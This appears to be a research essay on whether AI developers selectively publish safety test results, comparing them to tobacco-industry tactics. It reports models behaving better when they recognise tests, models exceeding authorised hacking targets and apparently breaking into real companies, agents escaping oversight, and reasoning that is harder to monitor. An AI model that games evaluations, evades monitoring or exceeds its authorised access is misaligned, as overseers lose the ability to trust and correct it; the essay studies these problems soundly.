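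A distraction would be difficult to recognise in AI research. A developer that funds work on future catastrophes might be drawing attention away from its chatbot's effects on lonely users, or it might believe that catastrophes are the bigger problem. Its grants would look the same either way. Historians could interpret the tobacco grants with some confidence because insiders had called the council that awarded them a "front".

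### Arguing with lawmakers and critics

The tobacco industry's most famous argument, that nobody has proved harm, is largely missing from the debate on AI regulation. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring types of justification for industry influence in their 100 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is needless red tape, in 15. Others appealed to competitiveness or the danger of falling behind another country. The tobacco argument is not among the 11. The closest is a rarer argument that regulators should let the technology mature first.

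A company that argues against regulation by pointing to its downsides does not need the public to doubt the danger of AI. It can say, without contradicting itself, that AI might be catastrophic and that a particular bill would give China the lead. But the articles date from late 2023 to early 2025, and companies may argue differently in private. Birhane and colleagues also list hiding or minimising harms among their mechanisms, so the old argument may survive in other forms.

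Attacks on critics occur, though the best examples do not involve safety evaluations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its work on AI ethics, after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said she had resigned. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the platform under Elon Musk's ownership. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect its employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The request was a precaution and does not show that OpenAI had retaliated against anyone.

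### Differences that make deception harder or easier

Cigarette executives spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, but the leaders of several AI companies openly say that theirs could be. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. Such warnings make it hard for a company to deny the danger later, and they can also be a legal liability. California cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company knew the risks and took too few precautions.

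However, AI developers' warnings are mostly about AI in general, while their reassurances are about particular products. A company can be sincere about the general danger and still mislead people about how well its safeguards work. So the best tobacco parallel may be the cigarette filter, a partly effective fix whose benefits the industry exaggerated.

Outsiders can also test a released model within days, whereas smokers took decades to develop cancer. Florida cites a journalist who pretended to be planning a mass shooting and got advice from ChatGPT. A company that falsely claims its chatbot always refuses such requests is therefore likely to be caught. But outsiders couldn't have tested the models that attacked Hugging Face, which were experimental and had some of their usual protections removed.

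Companies replace models quickly, which makes deception easier in some ways. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. If an academic takes a year to study a model and publish the results, the company may have withdrawn it by then and be able to say truthfully that the problem concerned an old product. But a developer that misrepresents a weakness has to repeat the deception or fix the problem with each new model, and outsiders get a new chance to catch it.

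Releasing a model quickly can also leave a company with less to hide, because it has done less testing. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private lawsuit, alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week. If so, OpenAI's staff would have known less about the model's dangers and had fewer bad results on file. In Ezell and Bucknall's terms, this is a failure to generate information, which leaks and court orders can't fix because the missing results never existed.

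Some of the most serious harms that AI might cause have not happened yet. Doctors could count cases of lung cancer, but an engineered pandemic that may never come has no victims to count. This makes false reassurance easier, since no event has contradicted it. A company could still hide a worrying test score, but deceit is also harder to prove, because experts who have seen every result may honestly disagree about the danger.

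The historical comparison works better for harms that have already occurred, which the lawsuits focus on. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of reinforcing users' delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general said the company claimed ChatGPT was safe while this was happening. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

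Perhaps the most important difference is that an AI developer often makes a safety claim and also chooses how to measure it, whereas cigarette makers did not decide what counted as lung cancer. An AI developer may write a test, choose the score that counts as dangerous, run the test and announce that its model scored below that level. Drug companies also design their own trials, but the FDA makes them name their measure of success beforehand.

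California's transparency law mostly leaves these choices to the developer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. In February his group accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that requirement when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation. A developer that honestly follows a weak plan would comply with the law as Johnston describes it, but readers could still trust the model too much.

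### What would show intent

To prove that a developer deliberately kept the public ignorant, an investigator would have to show that someone knew a result and withheld or altered it because of how the public would react. An email asking colleagues to drop a test from a system card because the score looked bad would be strong evidence. Successive drafts of the card might be enough if staff removed the test soon after a bad score and recorded no other reason. Someone involved in the decision could also testify about it under oath.

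The investigator would then have to rule out innocent reasons. The forum essay *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that developers should withhold some findings that could help people do harm, and calls for better ways to distinguish these from research that companies hoard without good reason. An email that says only "don't publish this" would not show why the finding was withheld. Statistics wouldn't either, because staff who check bad results harder than good ones can end up publishing mostly good ones without meaning to.

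No public evidence meets this standard for a frontier developer's safety evaluations. The Meta researcher's statement that his manager made him delete a recording comes fairly close, because it is first-hand and concerns a specific finding. But it is about virtual reality, and Meta disputes the employees' account of how it treats research.

The most detailed accounts of deception at a frontier developer concern what Altman told people inside OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes an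 earlier incident, in winter 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that alleged a series of deceptions. Murati, Sutskever and Amodei have since started competing companies, so their accounts call for some caution. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit mission (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether Murati was right about the safety board.

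If these accounts are accurate, they show someone giving colleagues false information about safety reviews, which is serious. They don't show that OpenAI removed a bad result from anything it published. A chief executive who misleads his board might also mislead the public, which is a reason to investigate whether he did.

California comes closer to alleging that OpenAI deceived the public. It says the company gave assurances that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. But the state also says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Some of the assurances may have been lies if staff saw the signs and ignored them, but if staff missed the signs, the company was careless and may have believed what it said.

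Florida states outright that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT was dangerous. But it claims personal knowledge only of their public statements, and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but can't yet vouch for. Much of its support comes from news stories, OpenAI's web pages and other people's lawsuits.

The states could win without proving intent, because consumer-protection laws generally forbid misleading statements whether or not the company intended to mislead. The documents that emerge during the cases may be more informative than the verdicts. In August 2026 the coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all documents and communications that might be relevant to the Hugging Face attack. Those records could show what OpenAI's staff knew about the company's safeguards, though probably not how they chose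 which test results to put in a system card.

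## Does selective release create doubt or false confidence?

Selective release can create doubt or false confidence, depending on the reader. The public evidence is stronger for false confidence, because companies present favourable scores to customers as reasons to trust a model. Opponents of AI rules have argued that there is no evidence of harm, but no one has traced that lack of evidence to results a developer withheld. There seems to be no published experiment on what people believe after reading a system card.

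### How one omission can mislead different readers

Suppose a developer runs eight tests of whether its chatbot makes users' delusions worse. Six go well and two go badly, and the developer publishes only the six. A clinic choosing a chatbot for its patients reads them and concludes that this one doesn't make delusions worse. The published results are true, but the clinic's staff, like the reader who saw only ten passes in the earlier example, are more confident than they would be if they had seen all the results.

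Meanwhile, a legislator is drafting a bill on chatbots and mental health. She is worried, but only the developer has the records needed for a proper study, and it has not published the two bad results. An opponent of the bill can truthfully tell her committee that no published study shows harm. She remains unsure, and the bill does not move forward.

If the developer had published nothing, the clinic would have had no scores to rely on, but the legislator's position would not have changed. Withholding everything therefore creates mainly doubt, while publishing a favourable selection can create both doubt and false confidence.

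| Audience | What usually reaches them | Likely effect of selective release |
|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Launch announcements with a few scores | False confidence in the product |
| Investors | Announcements, company filings and outside ratings | False confidence that the product won't cause costly harm |
| Legislators | Testimony, lobbying and published research | Doubt that a harm is real, or false confidence in voluntary safeguards |
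| Other scientists | System cards, papers and benchmarks | Either, since a question may look answered or too poorly documented to study |

The last column is an inference from what each group reads, and there is least evidence for investors. People who never read a system card can also get a developer's account through ratings. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade in 2026 partly for relatively strong transparency, and an investor might take that grade as a measure of how safe the company's models are.

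### From a test result to a sales claim

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a test score reaches customers. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the authorised target when given very hard or impossible hacking problems. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the previous model did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. It calls Astra the company's most aligned model and tells customers they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

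OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious, warning that Astra's ability to recognise tests limits what the alignment results show. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The announcement gives the 48% and 0% figures without that caution, though it does state that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

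The difference between OpenAI's announcement and its system card is much milder than ExxonMobil's practice of acknowledging global warming in journals and disputing it in advertisements, because OpenAI's two documents don't contradict each other. But a customer who read only the announcement would have more confidence in the result than the system card supports. A specialist who read the card was less easily persuaded. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could have passed many of the published tests without being better aligned.

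AI companies have sometimes given more reassurance than their evidence supported. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that developers used to claim their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, and argues that the companies' own reports did not support this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI later said that their most powerful models might have such capabilities. The later statements don't prove that the earlier ones were false, because the later models were more capable.

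### Safetywashing

A developer can also create false confidence by publishing an accurate score on a test that mostly measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in its title to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capability as progress on safety.

They first combined the results of 12 tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on common safety benchmarks. In the table, 1 means the two rankings were identical, 0 means they were unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

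| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

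The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the capability tests, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.84 between the score and a typical test. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked capability almost as closely as an ordinary capability test did. A developer that only trained a larger model could expect its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores to rise and its sycophancy score to get worse. If it published only the first two, readers would see improved safety scores even though the developer had done no safety work.

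Ren and colleagues give one example from a frontier developer, Google DeepMind. The BBQ benchmark also has unambiguous questions, which its creators included for comparison. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not accuse the company of intending to mislead.

An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer for someone asking about medicines, whatever the reason. But the same general improvement may also make the model more useful to a criminal, and the TruthfulQA score does not measure that.

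Later studies have found that the relationship between capability and safety depends heavily on the test. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, reports that more capable models generally behaved more safely, excluding runs in which the agent failed to carry out its task. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human-rights questions in people's lives, found little safety benefit from greater capability. On that test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

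Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that safety benchmarks also give conflicting results. They compared 18 models on three tests for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it had almost the worst score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. When judging records of other agents' behaviour, it wrongly called about 96% of the harmless ones unsafe.

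The AgentHarm score counts how much of the task the agent completed, whether or not it refused, so Llama may have looked safe partly because it wasn't capable enough to do the harmful tasks. On the third test, R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks that measure different things needn't agree. But a developer with several such scores can usually find one that looks good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and described widespread weaknesses in how they measure risk, so a developer may also choose a misleading benchmark by accident.

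### When the model recognises the test

Readers can end up with false confidence even if a developer publishes every result, because a model can behave better in tests than in use when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

The problem was already affecting published results in 2025. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model yet, but Apollo Research, which had tested the model, could not rule out that its low deception rate was partly due to recognising the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results of a set of tests in which models might resort to blackmail or murder. It didn't trust the results because the model had often recognised the scenarios, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison (2025). If recognising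 a test makes a model behave better, those results probably made the model look safer than it was, and Anthropic was right not to present them as reassurance.

Developers can't measure how often a model recognizes tests just by counting how often it mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards, it identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Someone who looked only at the spontaneous mentions would think the newer model recognized tests less often.

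The effect on safety scores is harder to establish. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots, some of them on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suppose the suspicion caused the whole difference. If the model suspected a test in one episode out of five, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 36% when the rate in real use was 39%. If it suspected a test in every episode, they would measure 24%.

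But suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a model might be more suspicious in episodes where the danger is obvious and it would have refused anyway. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then took the unsafe action because it thought it was expected to. Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In other experiments, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

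The newest system cards contain similarly mixed evidence. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic also reported that this had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Published safety scores may therefore be too favourable, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, describes such scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety.

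A developer can also have false confidence in its own models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low" because of the break-ins during its hacking tests. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of those break-ins for months.

### "No evidence of harm" as an argument against rules

Selective release could create doubt because AI companies control much of the evidence about their products. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if legislators wait for strong evidence before acting, they reward companies for not producing or sharing it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outsiders could learn little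 from it.

Companies also have a legal reason not to create such evidence. Casper and colleagues quote advice for businesses warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could help someone win a lawsuit. Hiscott (2025) makes a similar case in *Smokescreen* and quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

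Politicians have used the lack of evidence to oppose AI rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring precautions against catastrophic harm from the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

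However, this is a poor example of doubt created by selective release. No mass casualties had occurred, so companies had no evidence of them to hide. Companies might have had worrying test results, but nobody has shown that publishing a particular withheld result would have changed the outcome. The argument also did not stop legislation for long, because California's transparency law now covers the largest developers.

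The public record has gaps, though not always because someone withheld results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card and about three-quarters included some safety information, but this was often a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, with no mention of any test. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. Many of the developers may never have run safety tests.

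*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies fill government consultations with technical material, as one might expect if they were using science to confuse officials. In 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, businesses cited less evidence than other groups for comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little sign that public comments alone give companies control over what regulators know.

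Their result counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with studies. It is consistent with companies keeping useful results to themselves, because a company that did so would also have cited little evidence. The study counted sources and did not record whether companies argued that harm was unproven. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues analysed, companies seldom relied on that argument.

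### The costs of acting without evidence

Those who want more evidence before new rules are made point out that a mistaken rule also does harm, for instance by keeping a useful medical chatbot from people who can't afford a doctor. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that new rules should wait until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of catastrophic risk, so legislators should not act on speculative estimates.

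Treating every call for evidence as an industry tactic would also be unfair. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, called for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of its 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not originally mention. But another author was Alondra Nelson, who has done much to apply agnotology to AI companies.

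The two sides are closer than they seem, because Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they work. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban on some use of AI, but argue that it is not a reason to delay requiring developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents, since these rules would produce the missing evidence. For example, patients could still use medical chatbots if developers were required to test them and publish the results.

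The cost and consequences of such rules are still disputed. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registration practically negligible, which is more plausible for OpenAI than for a small company. They also answer the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. If it does, they argue, the evidence will have persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. This is a good answer to anyone who sincerely wants evidence, but it does not address the risk that legislators will overreact to a frightening result.

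### Are warnings about the future a distraction?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that AI companies have abandoned the tobacco industry's approach of casting doubt on harms. He says they instead draw attention away from present harms by warning that AI could one day destroy civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and lets companies claim that only they can control the technology.

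Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call to pause the development of new language models, but none of them paused. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the industry's language about existential risk and praising its voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril found no mention of societal collapse in a US government document from 2016 or a Commission document from 2021.

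This sequence does not show that the warnings caused the change. Language models improved greatly between 2021 and 2023, which could explain why officials began to worry about new risks. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have given similar warnings. Kayser-Bril also writes that executives rely more on science-fiction films than on facts, but he published the article in April 2026, before the public learned that AI models had broken into real companies during tests.

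The dispute over SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with his account. The bill addressed catastrophic risks, which opponents such as Lofgren dismissed as hypothetical. If the warnings were meant to protect the industry from regulation, they backfired in California, where they helped inspire a bill that OpenAI and other companies opposed.

Companies also still use the older argument. Kayser-Bril himself notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. A company could distract the public with one danger while casting doubt on another. However, OpenAI's card for Astra includes tests on self-harm, eating disorders and protections for teenagers, so its safety publications do not only cover future catastrophes.

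### How readers respond to safety information

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how companies use the language of their safety statements to establish their authority. But analyzing the text can't show what readers believed, and the closest experiments tested other kinds of document.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 of the 815 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had less confidence that testing could make AI safe and a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. This suggests that a single reading session can change people's beliefs about safety testing, though the evidence is imperfect because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading.

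The same result bears on Kayser-Bril's thesis. If warnings of catastrophe helped companies escape blame for everyday harms, readers might have held developers less responsible for those harms, but Hou and colleagues found evidence of little or no change in how much responsibility readers assigned to developers. They did not ask whether readers cared less about present harms, which would have been a more direct test.

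Two studies compared ways of presenting risks. In *RiskRAG* (2025), participants preferred a fuller risk report to an ordinary model card, rating it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the card. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public used either a short card or a long report to recommend or reject an AI system. Those using the card worked faster and produced better answers. Neither study tested the effect of leaving out bad results.

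Warnings don't reliably correct false confidence. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who saw warnings beside a chatbot's answers became more critical of individual answers, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found that some readers took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. This was a student's exploratory study of 52 people, so it is only a reason to check whether a system card's limitations section has the same effect.

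Certificates and trust labels have similarly inconsistent effects. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased people's trust in AI and another in which they did not.

A better experiment would start with a model for which researchers had the complete test record, say ten passes and four failures. They would write four versions of its system card and assign readers to them at random:

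- all 14 results
- only the ten passes
- the ten passes, with a note that the developer ran 14 tests
- no results at all

Half the readers of each version would then also read an article arguing that legislators should wait because no published study shows harm.

The researchers would ask readers how likely the model was to pass another test of the same kind, and whether they would use the model. The full record suggests a pass rate of about 71%. If readers who saw only the passes gave a much higher figure than those who saw everything, selection would have created false confidence. Answers from readers who saw the note about 14 tests would show whether knowing the number of tests was enough to correct it.

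To measure doubt, researchers would ask readers how certain they were that the model could cause harm and whether they supported a law requiring outside tests. Withholding results would be adding to doubt if the article reduced certainty and support more among readers who had not seen the failures than among those who had.

If readers' estimates of the pass rate had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 readers per version would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in the average estimate between two versions. Measuring whether the article affected some groups more than others would take several times as many readers. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with customers, investors, legislative staff and scientists, because a result from one audience might not hold for the others.

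## What can outsiders detect from public documents and their own tests?

Outsiders can't see a developer's full list of safety tests, but they can read its old system cards and its competitors' cards, and they can test most released models themselves. This lets them look for selective release in at least five ways. All five also produce false alarms, usually for ordinary reasons. Researchers retire old tests, companies update models without renaming them, and two laboratories rarely run a test the same way.

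### Listing the tests that disappear

The simplest method is to make a spreadsheet with a row for each test and a column for each model from the developer and its closest competitors, then mark which tests each company reported for each model. A gap is most suspicious when the developer reported the test for its previous model and its competitors still report it, because the developer then knows how to run the test and knows that readers expect it.

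Others have already done some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the dangerous-capability tests that seven developers had reported by July 2025, and the institute published a second list that November. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between versions of their models. These comparisons also make a dropped test easier to spot.

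*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studies 56 benchmarks and lists which of them developers used in recent releases. For example, OpenAI reported the social-bias test BBQ for GPT-5 in August 2025, but the list does not include it for GPT-5.2 that December or GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Anthropic still reported BBQ for two models in February 2026.

OpenAI may have decided that it didn't need to repeat a bias test for every update, or it may have run BBQ and left out the result. Outsiders can partly settle this, because BBQ's questions are public and anyone with access to GPT-5.4 can run them. If the model does well, OpenAI probably had no bad result to hide. Outsiders can't run this check with private tests, which include many of the tests for biological weapons.

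A test can also disappear because it has become too easy. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card that it introduced a new set of difficult conversations, modelled on real use, because models did so well on its older tests that the scores no longer showed progress. A report may also be late. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists two tests for xAI's Grok 4.1, on sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, and none for the beta version of Grok 4.20, which came out on February 17, 2026. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* is dated April 7, seven weeks later, so an outsider who checked in March might have recorded the delay as a refusal to publish.

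Outsiders can learn from which tests disappear as well as from how many. Suppose a developer reported 20 tests for its last model, which did worse than its predecessor on five of them, and then drops four of the 20 from its next card. If it picked the four at random, the chance that at least three would come from those five is about 3%. Retiring easy tests can't explain such a pattern, because models do best on easy tests.

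Even then, the outsider is using the previous model's results as a stand-in for unpublished ones. The developer may also have had a good reason to distrust the tests that went badly, or its staff may have looked for bugs only in those tests because of asymmetric attention.

### Running the same test again

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM checklist to look for missing details. Outsiders can also check a developer's published score by comparing it with somebody else's score on the same test.

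The main difficulty is finding two scores to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Only 180 pairs, or about one in 277, had scores from both the developer and an outsider.

When several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The share is only 7.2% among all pairings of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, presumably because many of those pairings have no two scores on the same measure.

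These disagreements are not evidence that developers exaggerate, because Reuel and colleagues do not report which side had the higher score, and some of the largest gaps are between outside groups. On the mathematics test MATH-500, outside organisations' scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On another test, Hugging Face scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9%, while Arcadia Impact, another outside group, scored it at 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two groups may have tested different models. The software that matched benchmark names was also right for only 77.4% of the 200 names checked, so some of the 94 disagreements may compare scores from different tests.

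To look for bias, the outsider has to subtract one score from the other and see whether the differences tend to favour the developer. The research group Epoch AI published the numbers needed for this check on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
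| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

(Epoch AI also included a Mistral model, but Mistral had not published a score of its own, so Epoch AI used an outsider's score that the company had endorsed.)

Epoch AI tested each model separately, found no significant difference for any of them, and concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. However, its scores have a standard error of two to three points, so it could have detected exaggeration in a single model only if it was at least about four to six points. The seven differences are a little more suggestive together, because six favour the developer, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The average difference is 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way, so the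 developers may have exaggerated by up to three points on average or not at all.

A developer also has little reason to exaggerate its GPQA score, because anyone can check it. It has more room to exaggerate on tests that outsiders can't repeat. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, some of the card's headline results depend on Anthropic's private testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally.

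Two scores for one model can differ for many innocent reasons. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describes one case. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, but the model later scored lower in outside testing. OpenAI had used "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more computation on each problem. Its figure was therefore probably an upper limit for a version the public didn't get.

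The set-up affects safety scores too. In Gringras's experiments, one scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, which alone would exceed a five-point threshold for disagreement. Yet 96.5% of the results in Reuel and colleagues' collection lack at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developer had given none of those settings.

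The model may also have changed between the two tests. For *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of about 100 small tasks on leading models every day for two weeks in August. Scores changed enough from day to day that the top three models kept swapping places. In an earlier trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model. *Silent Updates* notes that Google lets customers use a name that always points to its latest stable Gemini model. An outsider who uses that name in June may therefore not be testing the model Google described in March.

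Matching scores in two publications can also mislead, because both may come from a single measurement. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared the first and final versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that several figures had changed. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made corrections to give users its best estimate. That may well be true, but the same variation lets a company choose which results to report. If runs typically vary by two points, a company that reports the best of five will overstate its score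 by 2.3 points on average. Outsiders should save the first version of every announcement so that they can detect later changes.

When outsiders and a developer get different scores on a dangerous-capability test, where a low score is reassuring, it is especially useful to know whose score is higher. Outsiders usually have less computing power, less time and less knowledge of how to get the best out of a model, so they should normally score lower. If they score higher on a hacking test than the developer reported, their inexperience can't explain it. The developer may have tested an earlier version or one that refused some of the tasks, but it should be able to say so.

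### Counting the clean results

A developer that hides its bad results may publish an implausible number of good ones. Suppose outsiders find problems in 20% of comparable tests, and the developer would find them at the same rate. Each test then has an 80% chance of a clean result. If the tests are independent, the chance that 12 in a row are clean is 0.8¹², or about 6.9%, and the chance for 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. An outsider who sees 20 published results, all clean, would have some reason to think that others are missing.

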